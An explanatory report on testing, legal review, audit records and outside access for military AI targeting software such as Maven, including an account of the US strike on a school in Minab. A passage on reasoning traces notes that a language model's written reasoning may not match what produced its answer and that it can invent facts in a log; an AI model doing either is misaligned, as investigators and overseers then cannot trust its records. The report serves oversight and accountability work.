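The officials who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to assess, including some in fields they did not know well. They thought this increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. These officials had reason to object to cuts to their own office, but the evidence that posts and programmes fell does not depend on their accounts. GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or merger.

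The staff also feared that the armed services could avoid some operational tests by using the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for fielding new equipment that skips many of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand its oversight of such programmes. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require that oversight explicitly.

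Outsiders now have less information about testing, too. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that two members of Congress wrote to Hegseth in August 2026 to ask why he had cut the office and why he had classified weapons reports that used to be public. Readers will find it hard to judge a claim that a system passed its tests if they can't learn how many trials were run or under what conditions.

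GAO's findings cover weapons programmes in general and do not show that Maven or any other targeting software went untested. But such software needs testers who understand machine learning, statistics and targeting, and a small office with too many programmes will struggle to keep these people on one system for long.

### Section 1533

Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the defence secretary to set up a team to assess and oversee AI models. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says that the team must develop a framework for how the whole department develops and buys AI. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the framework could cover both a ranking program on a server and the software in a drone.

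AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives deadlines of June 2026 for the team and June 2027 for the framework, which is to include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and principles of ethical use. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* adds that the department must assess its major AI systems by 2028 and that the team ends by 2030.

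This is late for Maven, which already had more than 100,000 users in September 2026. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore want the Pentagon to pay for more testing of targeting software in the meantime.

The team may also lack independence. According to AGORA, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer leads it. Cameron Stanley, who has held that post in 2026, has publicly promoted Maven. His office knows the technology well, but it would be judging systems it also wants the armed forces to adopt. Congress tried to avoid this conflict for weapons when it created DOT&E.

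### Legal reviews and tools that change their use

A state conducts a legal weapons review to determine whether it can lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires this review. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that the duty probably binds every state as customary law.

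Lawyers reviewing a new shell can study its blast and fragments and expect other shells of the same design to behave the same way. For software, they depend much more on test results. A lawyer who reads that a detector is 95 percent accurate needs to know where the test images came from, what counted as a correct answer, and whether users can check the output by other means.

It is not settled whether every decision-support system needs such a review. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend making reviews mandatory by treating these systems as a "means or method of warfare". A state that regards them as office software could decide that they need no review.

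Assaad and Dorsey identify further difficulties even when a review takes place. Companies develop much of the software for civilians, so its original purpose may have little to do with the military one. Models can change after the review, and so can their use. Maven, for example, began as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting tool after its operators experimented with it. Assaad and Dorsey call this change of use "intention creep" and argue that it should trigger a new review.

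Suppose lawyers approve a detector that counts lorries on a border road so that aid agencies can plan for refugees. It mistakes about one bus in ten for a lorry. This hardly affects the traffic estimate, so the lawyers have no reason to object. A year later, an intelligence unit connects the same detector to a program that looks for military convoys. The code and weights are the same, and the old accuracy figure is still correct, but a bus full of refugees may now appear on a list of possible targets. If the rules require a review only when the army buys or changes the software, this can happen without anyone breaking them.

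An army could specify the approved use in the review document, including the permitted task, users, region, model version and threshold for showing a detection. Changing any of these would then require at least a short check, and moving from counting vehicles to proposing targets would require a full review. This would inconvenience units that like to experiment, and they might stop asking for approval unless the army gave them a quick way to get an answer.

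Software that passes a good review may still be used unlawfully. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle have satisfied the formal criteria of Article 36. They see problems mainly in how the Israeli military used the systems, particularly the speed of targeting and the number of targets, which a review of the program alone would not cover.

### The British approach

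Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. They apply to AI across the ministry, whether or not it is part of a weapon. They would therefore cover a British version of Maven, regardless of who selects the target. The rules call for senior officers responsible for AI, assessments of ethical risk, and testing throughout a system's life.

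The British ministry's rules cover more systems than Directive 3000.09, which makes them a better starting point for software that may move from logistics to targeting without a change in its code. But wide coverage can create a lot of paperwork for harmless tools, and the ministry applies the rules to itself. The value of requiring tests throughout a system's life depends on the quality of those tests. A test of a detector on 300 images could not show a failure rate below 1 in 100 under either country's rules.

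### Field early and keep testing

Supporters of faster fielding can cite the limits of testing in their favour. If laboratory conditions never match the war and the enemy changes methods every few months, the results of a three-year test programme may be precise but out of date. Troops could instead receive an early version, report its faults and get a corrected one within days. Maven's history in Ukraine gives this argument some support, because an attempt to use the software revealed the gap in its training data. Delay also leads to more deaths if the existing method is worse than the new one.

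DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, accepts much of this. It wants to combine tests by companies, developers and users, and to collect data from early versions that troops are already using. It also wants diagnostics built into software to reveal faults sooner. In December 2025, GAO likewise recommended that the Pentagon revise its policies to require repeated testing and continuing advice from users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five.

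The case is strong for maintenance software, because a mechanic can check each forecast and every use is also a trial. Users of targeting software rarely get such clear answers. Suppose an army has used a system 1,000 times without learning of a mistake, but has reliably established what was at the site in only 100 cases. Then n in the 3/n rule is 100, and the upper bound on the error rate is 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Even 3 percent could be too low if the 100 were the easy cases, such as sites on open ground that a drone could film afterwards.

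Faults can also kill people before anyone discovers them. If an army discovers one in ten of a system's mistakes, the system will have made an average of ten mistakes by the time the army discovers one. A company can release a faulty photo app and fix it later with an update. Assaad and Dorsey similarly argue that correcting errors after release is much harder to defend when the errors kill people.

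Companies in the second DASH experiment had two weeks to build their tools, which Claude said left no time to include "all the checks and balances". He thought two weeks was acceptable for an experiment but not for a system that forces would use.

An army can get many of the benefits of early fielding by running a new system alongside its existing staff and hiding the output from them. Nobody acts on the software's advice, so its errors during the trial don't kill anyone. Analysts later compare the software's output with the staff's conclusions and investigate every disagreement, since those cases are more likely to contain a mistake. This tests the system in the actual weather and terrain of the war. However, it takes time from skilled people and misses errors that the software and staff share. It also can't show how officers will behave once they see the recommendations.

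The army could then release the system in stages, beginning with tasks in which a mistake does little harm. It would need to decide in advance which results would make it stop. Suppose it requires a failure rate of no more than 1 in 1,000 and carefully checks the first 200 uses. A system that just met the standard would have less than a 2 percent chance of failing twice or more in those uses, so two failures would be good grounds for withdrawing it. If the army set the limit only after the failures, in the middle of a campaign that depended on the software, commanders would have a strong incentive to decide that two failures were acceptable.

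## What records would let an investigator reconstruct a recommendation?

Tests can estimate how often a system will make mistakes, but after a wrong strike an investigator needs to know how one particular mistake happened. Suppose an officer approved a strike on the lorry full of irrigation pipes, and the system's log contains a single line about it:

```
11:36:41  target 0417 approved  user 2291
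```

From this line, the investigator can see who approved the target and when, but not how old the images were, which version of the classifier was running, what was on the officer's screen, or whether anyone had objected. With nothing else to go on, she would probably blame the officer.

Logs often leave out what an investigator needs because programmers write them to find faults in their own software. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) contrasts them with audit records, which must make sense to an outsider, possibly years later and with access to only part of the system. Audit records therefore need fixed fields, an entry for every decision, and protection against tampering, which hashes can help provide.

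*Brain API* (2026), which describes software for controlling AI agents, tested whether six questions an auditor might ask about a decision could be answered from the record alone. An ordinary approval log was enough to answer two. It didn't record the alternatives, which of several capabilities the system had chosen, or the information needed to reproduce the decision. The developers' own record was enough to answer all six, but they had also chosen the questions.

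### One record, field by field

A fuller record for the lorry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Images | Satellite image from 09:40, haze; drone video, 11:15 to 11:32; full copies of both |
| Reports | Two reports, both with the same source code |
| Software | Detector 4.2, classifier 7.1, ranking program 3.0, and a hash of each |
| Settings | Threshold 0.70; user 1180 lowered it from 0.80 two days earlier |
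| Approved use | Proposing vehicles for an analyst to check |
| Outputs | Missile launcher 0.71, flatbed lorry 0.24, other 0.05; priority 86; rank 3 of 40 |
| Alternatives | Wait for a picture from a lower angle; ranked below a strike because no drone was free for 50 minutes |
| Screen | Copy of the display at 11:36:05: red diamond, "missile launcher", drone picture |
| Actions | Drone picture open for 9 seconds; satellite image never opened; approval at 11:36:41 |
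| People | Officer, commander and legal adviser, with the authority each one used |
| Objections | Analyst, 10:20: "load could be pipes"; no reply |
| Outcome | Photograph from the ground four days later: irrigation pipes |

The officer may deserve some blame for approving the strike in 36 seconds without opening the satellite image, but the copy of the display shows no score beside the label and no sign of the analyst's objection. The lorry's score was 0.71, so it would not have reached the map under the old threshold of 0.80. The investigator would want to ask user 1180 why the threshold changed, and the designers why the objection never appeared.

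A record that began when the officer opened the target would contain none of this. Assaad and Dorsey want developers to build in auditability from the start, covering every stage from developing a target to assessing the strike. The "approved use" field would help detect the "intention creep" they warn about. Here, lawyers had approved the software for proposing vehicles to an analyst, and the record would show whether an analyst had checked the lorry before it went to the officer.

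Objections need their own field, because a final decision rarely includes the arguments against it. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a system in which several AI modules discuss a proposal. The system saves each objection, its source, and a rationale linking the outcome to the modules' contributions. A reader can then check whether anyone dealt with the objection. In the lorry example, the most useful entry in the table may be "no reply", because it shows that an objection went unanswered.

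HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB point out that an officer may also learn things outside the software, by radio or from other soldiers. If a scout had reported a launcher to the officer by radio, the record above would make the approval look far less reasonable than it was. The system could prompt the officer for a one-sentence explanation, or save the radio traffic.

### Keeping the evidence

The system should save a copy of everything the recommendation depended on, because a link to the satellite image is of little use if the image's owner later deletes or replaces it. Where the system cannot copy an outside database, it can record the link, the search terms and a hash of the result. An investigator can use the hash to check whether a surviving copy is the right one, but not to recover a deleted file.

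An armed force can also lose track of evidence that it still has. On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a car-bomb factory run by Islamic State in Hawija, Iraq, and another F-16 filmed the damage the next morning. In 2022 the Dutch defence ministry told a commission of inquiry that the military had judged this footage irrelevant and overwritten it. According to the ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2025), the footage turned up in March 2025 in an archive at Leeuwarden air base, during a search conducted for a court case.

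The inquiry, Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026), had been asking for the footage since 2021. The ministry had given it a video of 2 minutes and 17 seconds, which turned out to be a montage from several recordings, without the pilots' voices. The montage included 26 seconds of the supposedly overwritten footage, which nobody had recognised. If the montage had come with a record of its sources, the commission could have seen that an original existed and asked for it by name.

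A second inquiry found no sign that anyone had deliberately withheld the footage. Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2026) attributes the failure to causes including misunderstandings, staff changing jobs, and confused terminology and working methods. Soldiers returning from missions had decided for themselves what to archive, and government auditors had found original data carriers in safes without back-ups. In June 2026 the ministry still had no single definition of a mission archive, according to Ministerie van Defensie's *Rapport Fase 1* (2026), a note on an inspectorate's findings. Software that saves the same fields for every recommendation would remove some of this discretion, but staff would still need to know where the files were.

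Full records of actual strikes are practical to store. If each record takes 10 gigabytes, mostly for video, the 13,000 targets that Maven helped to strike in Iran would need 130 terabytes, which fits on fewer than ten large hard drives. But software also assesses many objects that nobody attacks, and full records of a million detections would take 10,000 terabytes every day if the software made that many daily.

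*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes three levels of detail: the time and a few other facts for every event, more context for a sample of the events that cross a threshold, and a full record for high-stakes decisions. At one kilobyte each, brief records of a million detections would take up only one gigabyte.

In targeting, however, an object the software left off the map can matter as much as the target. Under a simple version of this scheme, the system would keep almost nothing about the possible group of people beside the lorry, which it left off the map because of its score of 0.69. An army could avoid this by keeping every detection near an approved target, whatever its score.

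### Many suppliers, and equipment that goes offline

A recommendation often depends on programs from several companies, each with its own log. *Data and Decision Traceability for the Welder's Arc* (2025) describes this problem in an American prototype that assesses threats from objects in space and recommends responses. The operator saw only the recommendation, not the chain of algorithms that led to it. More than 80 companies, agencies and universities were taking part in early 2025. *Towards an AI-enabled Space Battle Management System* (Latif, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) reports over 100 contributors later that year.

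The remedy is a standard header on every message that one program sends to another. The header contains the message's number, the numbers of the messages it was based on (its "parents"), and the name of the algorithm that produced it. An investigator can start at the recommendation and follow the parents back to the original sensor data. In the lorry example, she might find that the two intelligence reports had the same parent.

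The method works only if every program takes part, because a private data exchange between one supplier's program and another breaks the chain. The organisation running the message system can also delete old messages or set them to expire, so Latif and colleagues store hashes of the messages in a shared ledger that no single participant can rewrite. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes this ledger. It might work as well to have two or three institutions hold copies of the hashes, which would be simpler.

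Someone also has to keep the whole chain of records together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this job to whoever runs the software that coordinates the AI agents. In a contractor-operated system like Maven, that could make the contractor responsible for the main evidence about its own product, so the military would be wise to keep a second copy.

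Equipment near the front may have no connection for days. It can store its records, number them consecutively and upload them later. If the upload contains numbers 811 to 846 but not 829, the investigator knows that one is missing. Clocks also drift. One that gains a second a day will be half a minute fast after a month, so the equipment should record how far off its clock is when it reconnects. If the enemy destroys the equipment before the upload, the records are lost unless it has already sent at least a brief version.

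### Running the recommendation again

In a replay, an investigator feeds the saved data to the same software to see whether it again identifies, for example, a lorry as a missile launcher. This requires the exact version of each program, which an army that updates its software every week will soon have replaced.

Storing old versions of an image classifier costs almost nothing. A model with 50 million weights takes about 200 megabytes, so a year of weekly versions would fit in roughly 10 gigabytes. A large language model can take up thousands of times as much space as one such version, and its supplier may refuse to hand it over. Even after the Pentagon's decision to remove Claude from its systems, for example, anyone who wants to rerun a summary that Claude wrote early in the Iran war will need the version that wrote it. Contracts could require suppliers to preserve every version used in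 targeting, and the software needed to run it, even after the customer leaves.

If nobody kept a copy of the program, an auditor can train a second model to imitate it from its recorded inputs and outputs. Latif and colleagues did this for a program that rates estimates of satellite orbits, using more than 100,000 tracks, and the imitation's ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the original's. They use the imitation to detect when the original starts behaving oddly. An imitation would be less useful for investigating a strike, because imitations tend to be least accurate on unusual cases, and a lorry carrying pipes may be one.

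Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Engineers can reduce this variation by saving and reusing the random number generator's starting number, or by making the model always choose the most likely word. The model's calculations can still differ slightly between runs, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. For example, a computer that keeps four digits gets 1,000 if it adds 0.4 to 1,000 and then adds another 0.4, but 1,001 if it adds the two small numbers together first. When two words are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer.

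The system should therefore save the original answer, and the investigator should run the replay many times. If 97 of 100 replays recommend striking the lorry, the fault will probably recur in similar cases. If only three do, the officer received an unlikely answer, and testers who ran the case once would probably have missed it.

### Why a replay is not an explanation

A successful replay confirms that the software would make the same recommendation again, but doesn't explain why. Similarly, an auditor can check from *Brain API*'s record that the system chose the highest-ranked option its rules allowed, but not whether the ranking made sense. Solozobov accepts this limit for machine learning in general. A complete record lets an investigator reconstruct the cause of a decision made by hand-written rules, but for a learned model it covers only the inputs, the output and the authority to act,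 not the model's internal reasoning.

An investigator can learn more by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the ranking. Suppose she removes the duplicate intelligence report and the lorry falls from third place to twenty-first. She now knows that the software put the lorry near the top because it counted one informer twice. She can run this test only if the system saved the inputs separately, not just the finished target package.

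An investigator cannot replay the decisions of the people involved. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's recorded data corrected the first official account. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* recounts that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had announced that the aircraft was flying at 520 miles an hour at 7,500 feet and descending towards the ship. The data reportedly showed it flying at about 400 miles an hour at 12,000 feet and climbing.

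The times of events were also informative. In the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Crowe says that a radar operator mistakenly reported that the plane was descending only after the captain had received permission to fire, 20 to 30 seconds before the captain fired. The mistaken report therefore could not have been why he was given permission.

But the data did not establish why the crew believed the aircraft was descending. Navy investigators attributed the mistake to the stress of combat. *The Vicennes incident*, a study from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines another possibility, that the computer-assigned tracking numbers of the airliner and another aircraft had been swapped. A crew member who entered the airliner's old number could then have read the other aircraft's altitude. To test this, investigators need to know what each person typed and what each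 screen showed, as well as where the airliner was. The record of the lorry includes a copy of the display for the same reason.

### Reasoning traces as records

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require and preserve language models' reasoning traces. They also suggest that suppliers declare any limits on how well people can interpret their systems. The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers also log the plans an agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions.

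A model's written reasoning may not match what produced its answer, so an investigator should treat it only as evidence of what the model wrote and check it against records from other software. If the trace for the lorry includes the sentence "I checked the list of protected sites and found none nearby," the database's search records can show whether a search took place at that time and, if so, which area it covered.

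The system should save both its private reasoning and the text the officer saw, because a misleading influence may appear in only one of them. Some suppliers show customers only a summary of that reasoning, so an army would need to ask for the original in its contract.

Ordinary software, rather than the model, should automatically record the model's inputs and outputs, and the model should not be able to edit the record. A language model can invent facts in a log just as it can in an answer. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) doubts that large language models are suitable for logging, although they may help people work through existing reports.

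### Standards and flight recorders

Existing standards cover parts of such a record. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and their operators to keep the logs for at least six months, but it excludes purely military systems. Six months would also be too short, since the Hawija footage resurfaced almost ten years after the strike. The American standards agency NIST lists what an audit entry should contain but doesn't specify a format. PROV, a standard from the web standards body W3C, can link each piece of data to its origin and to whoever changed it, but has no dedicated place for the reasons behind a decision.

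IEEE 7001, from an international engineering association, is the standard closest to the subject. It sets graded levels of transparency for autonomous systems, with separate requirements for groups such as users and the people a system affects. An army could use it to specify how much each group should be able to learn. But it covers a system's general design and does not specify which records to keep of a particular decision.

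Solozobov compared more than 25 record formats and found that none covered all four of the model, the rules, the links between systems and the human authorisation. He says his own format is the only one that does. Nobody seems to have tried it in a targeting system, but the gaps he lists in the other formats would be a sensible starting point for a military standard.

Aircraft flight recorders are a popular model for such records. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, suggests that automated systems could carry similar "black boxes" so that independent analysts can reconstruct an accident. The best feature to copy is that regulators, not the crew, set in advance the minimum list of measurements that every airliner of a given class must record.

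The comparison with flight recorders is weaker in other respects. An airline knows when one of its aircraft has crashed, but an army may never learn that it hit the wrong building, so someone would have to examine records at random as well as after complaints. Cockpit voice recorders overwrite old sound after a few hours or a day. A targeting system would need to keep its records much longer, because complaints about a strike may take years to surface. The public did not learn until 2019 that Dutch aircraft had bombed Hawija. Aviation also has independent bodies that read the recorders, whereas the Dutch Safety Board may not investigate events in armed conflict. Records would be much less useful if no independent body could examine them.

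### What an enemy could learn from the log

A complete log would be valuable to an enemy because it would reveal how sharp the images were, where the army was watching, and perhaps clues to informers' identities. It would also show which camouflage works. For example, an enemy who learned that launchers under a certain kind of netting scored 0.60, below the threshold, would use more of that netting.

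The information can stay sensitive for a long time. In 2025, almost ten years after the Hawija attack, the Dutch defence minister agreed to show a recording of it, but he had the operational data removed first. He withheld a wider view because it revealed too much about how F-16s operate, and partner countries still fly them.

An army could encrypt the log and divide the key among, for example, the air force, the defence ministry's inspector and a court, so that any two could open it. A thief who broke into one office could not read the log, and the air force could not block an inquiry by withholding its part of the key. Informers' names could stay in a separate file, with only codes in the main record. Devices at the front could encrypt each entry with a key that cannot decrypt it, in case the enemy captures the equipment.

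These precautions slow an investigation, and they do not protect data while people are using it. But much of this information already exists in the army's own systems, and the added danger comes mainly from gathering it in one place and keeping it for years. Guarding the log carefully and limiting what it contains is a better response to that danger than keeping no log.

### How people behave when the system is recording

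Logging may make officers more careful. An officer who knows that an inspector will see whether he opened a satellite image has a reason to open it. An analyst may also be more willing to object if the system preserves her objection and requires a reply.

But people can also learn to produce records that make their review look more careful than it was. In the submarine system that HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB imagine, the officer has to confirm each step with a click, which the software logs. In their example of a camp under threat, a warning blinks until the officer clicks on it, and the logged click is meant to show that the officer was aware of the threat. But the log proves only that somebody clicked, and an officer with 40 targets to review may click just to stop the blinking. The log would then look as though the officer had read and understood every warning.

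A record that an officer dismissed a warning could protect the wrong people. After a bad strike, the software's designers could use it to blame the officer, even if the screen had shown a hundred similar warnings that day. The record should therefore include how many warnings the officer received during the shift and how quickly the officer dismissed them. Analysts might also protect themselves by adding "could be civilian" to every image, and officers would soon stop reading their comments. Others might move difficult conversations to the telephone, which the system does not record.

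None of the logging proposals described here includes an experiment to test which of these effects is stronger. An army could run one by planting false targets, introducing detailed logging in a randomly chosen half of its targeting teams, and comparing how many of the false targets each half rejects. If the logged teams opened more images but rejected no more false targets, logging would have made their reviews look more thorough without improving them.

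## Who is allowed to look, and what have investigations of real strikes found?

An investigator can't use a complete log of the strike on the lorry if she isn't allowed to open it. The people with the fullest access usually belong to the armed force she wants to investigate, and everyone else sees only part of the evidence.

| Who might audit | What they can usually see | What they usually cannot see |
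|---|---|---|
| The force itself | Logs, images, messages and the people involved | A supplier's code and training data, unless the contract grants access |
| Inspectors general | Nearly everything the defence ministry holds | Whatever the minister closes off on security grounds |
| Legislatures | Budgets, classified briefings, summaries | Most raw records |
| Courts | Documents that a judge orders a party to produce | Anything the government successfully claims as a state secret |
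| Allies | Shared intelligence and joint operations | A partner's own systems and their error rates |
| Vendors | Code, model weights, training data, test results | How the military used the product |
| Outside researchers | Satellite images, video, wreckage, witnesses | Nearly everything inside a headquarters |

In the United States, the Pentagon's inspector general comes closest to having both access and independence. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry to protect operations or intelligence, but must then explain the decision to Congress.

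Members of Congress mostly depend on what the Pentagon sends them. Air Force Times reports that on 12 March 2026, after the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether anyone had used AI, including the Maven Smart System, to identify the school as a target. In July, more than two dozen senators demanded an unclassified account of the strike within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was continuing and there was nothing to announce.

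Congress also heard witnesses warn on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments on operators support that warning, but Congress would need the records to find out what happened in a particular headquarters.

Court cases sometimes bring out evidence that other investigators couldn't get. The Hawija footage was found during a search for a court case, after a commission had spent years asking for it. American courts are less likely to produce such evidence, because the government can withhold state secrets and judges have usually dismissed lawsuits over air strikes abroad before examining the evidence.

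A vendor may not know how the military used its model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*. Press accounts disagree about what Claude does in Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. If Anthropic's staff know no more than Amodei does, an auditor could not resolve this disagreement by interviewing them.

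### Internal and external transparency

In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper for the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, Marijan (2025) writes that militaries tend to favour voluntary measures for internal transparency, which give their own operators a general understanding of a system. External transparency means sharing information with other governments or the public, and she finds it unclear whether states will offer much of it, even to their allies. She expects armed forces to audit their own systems and thinks they are unlikely to let outsiders do so.

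Internal transparency is useful because an operator who knows that a detector fails in snow can allow for it the same day. But the force still judges its own mistakes and can drop voluntary measures when they become inconvenient. In 2025 Hegseth told the Pentagon's testing office to stop any work that the law did not require.

Classification and trade secrecy can protect the same document. The US Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold information because it is classified or because it contains a company's trade secrets, so a journalist who requests a detector's test results might not get them even if they were declassified. Trade secrecy can also keep information from people with security clearances. An inspector might be allowed to read every strike log but not to see the training images, because the contract let the supplier keep them.

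Access also does little for people who cannot interpret what they receive. Marijan cites the researchers Ananny and Crawford, who ask whether the people expected to provide oversight have the motivation and skills for it. A committee that received a thousand pages of test data would need someone who could tell whether the trials were independent.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an air attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reconstructs the morning from video, satellite images and interviews. When the school's staff heard that Tehran was being bombed, they phoned parents to collect their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own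 father was on his way. The first father heard the explosions ten minutes after he left.

There is strong evidence that the United States hit the school. The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the naval base next door, and no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. The newspaper reported that by 11 March a preliminary U.S. military investigation had found the United States responsible. President Trump first blamed Iran and said in June, "I don't think it was us."

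The Associated Press could not establish how many missiles hit the school. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays reports from larger outlets, gives the number as two.

The building had once been part of the base, which belongs to the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the two, according to The New York Times. The school also gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that a play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school had its own website.

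The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, when Newsweek published O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Much of what the public knows about them comes from a September Bloomberg investigation, which Kalinin (2026) summarised in *Удар США по школе в Иране* ("US strike on a school in Iran") for the Ukrainian outlet Focus.

Published death tolls differ, partly because the early ones came from Iranian officials before anyone had published a list of names. Reuters (2026) cited Iran's ambassador as saying that 150 students were killed, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives more than 170 dead, mostly students. Other counts follow.

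| Who gave the figure | Dead | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, on the day | At least 108 | Not stated | Associated Press |
| Iranian officials, by 11 March | At least 175 | Most | The New York Times |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Not stated | Associated Press |
| Airwars, a research group in London | 157 to 168 | At least 123 | Associated Press |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 | Kalinin |
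| Minab prosecutor, final count | 156 | 120 pupils | Crust News |
| Newsweek, November | 156 | 120 | O'Connor |

Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, which makes its figure the firmest minimum for the death toll. The prosecutor's count includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and an unborn child. It lists 73 of the pupils as boys, although many reports call the building a girls' school.

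### An old entry in the target database

US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters directing the war, created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that still labelled the school as a military target. An analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

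A database like this becomes less accurate over time even if every entry was correct at first. If one in 200 listed buildings passed from military to civilian use each year, and nobody updated the entries, about 5 percent would be wrong after ten years.

CENTCOM had other chances to catch the mistake. Intelligence officers are supposed to check older entries against recent satellite images. Target vetting, a formal process that tests the intelligence behind a target, is optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It remains unclear whether CENTCOM vetted the target.

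Senior commanders were apparently warned before the war about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets in Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report in which officials said the commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" and that this led directly to the strike on the school.

The Pentagon had also cut the teams that work to limit civilian harm, whose staff might have checked the Minab site before the strike. According to Kalinin's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, it cut them by about 90 percent. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it checked the site. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that cuts there stopped its work on the no-strike lists, which name protected sites such as schools and hospitals.

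The cuts removed a safeguard but did not cause the error, which had gone uncorrected since before 2019. Bryant said people at the Pentagon already knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there. A team of ten might have found the school, but nobody can say how likely that was without knowing which targets it would have reviewed.

### What did the software do?

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Albergotti's sources also blamed people. They said the base would have been a deliberate target, which staff select in advance, and had probably been on a list the military had built over decades. According to them, the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that software might even have prevented the strike, because comparing old and new images could have revealed the walls and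 entrances.

By the autumn, reports about the inquiry described a larger role for AI. Kalinin reports that some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven, which combines more than 150 data sources, to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Crust News, citing a later Bloomberg report, says the inquiry's findings included overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence and out-of-date imagery.

The two accounts are compatible, because staff could have relied on Maven to catch old entries even if they chose the target by other means. This would be an unusual form of automation bias, in which staff treated the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. A mark without a warning looks the same whether the software checked the entry and found no problem or never checked it.

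Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. Maven could not have displayed the analyst's note if nobody had sent it to Maven. But an auditor would also ask whether Maven showed the age of the entry, and what manuals and training had led users to expect. Palantir's claim that there is no evidence would be more convincing if outsiders could examine the logs.

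The fuller record proposed in section 8 could settle much of this dispute. Without it, the public has only conflicting accounts from unnamed officials and a company, and each side has a reason to blame something or someone else.

### Nine months without a published report

After an important strike, the US military normally assesses the result in three stages. It completed the first two within a week of the Minab strike. These cover basic questions, such as whether the missile hit and damaged its intended target. A missile that hits the wrong building can pass that check if the database wrongly lists the building as the target.

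In the third stage, analysts, generally from the DIA, review all the available intelligence. CNN reported that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, although it almost always follows a strike of this importance. One source told CNN this was because the review could not run at the same time as a separate investigation led by a general from outside CENTCOM. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment undermined Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The DIA's director later lost his job.

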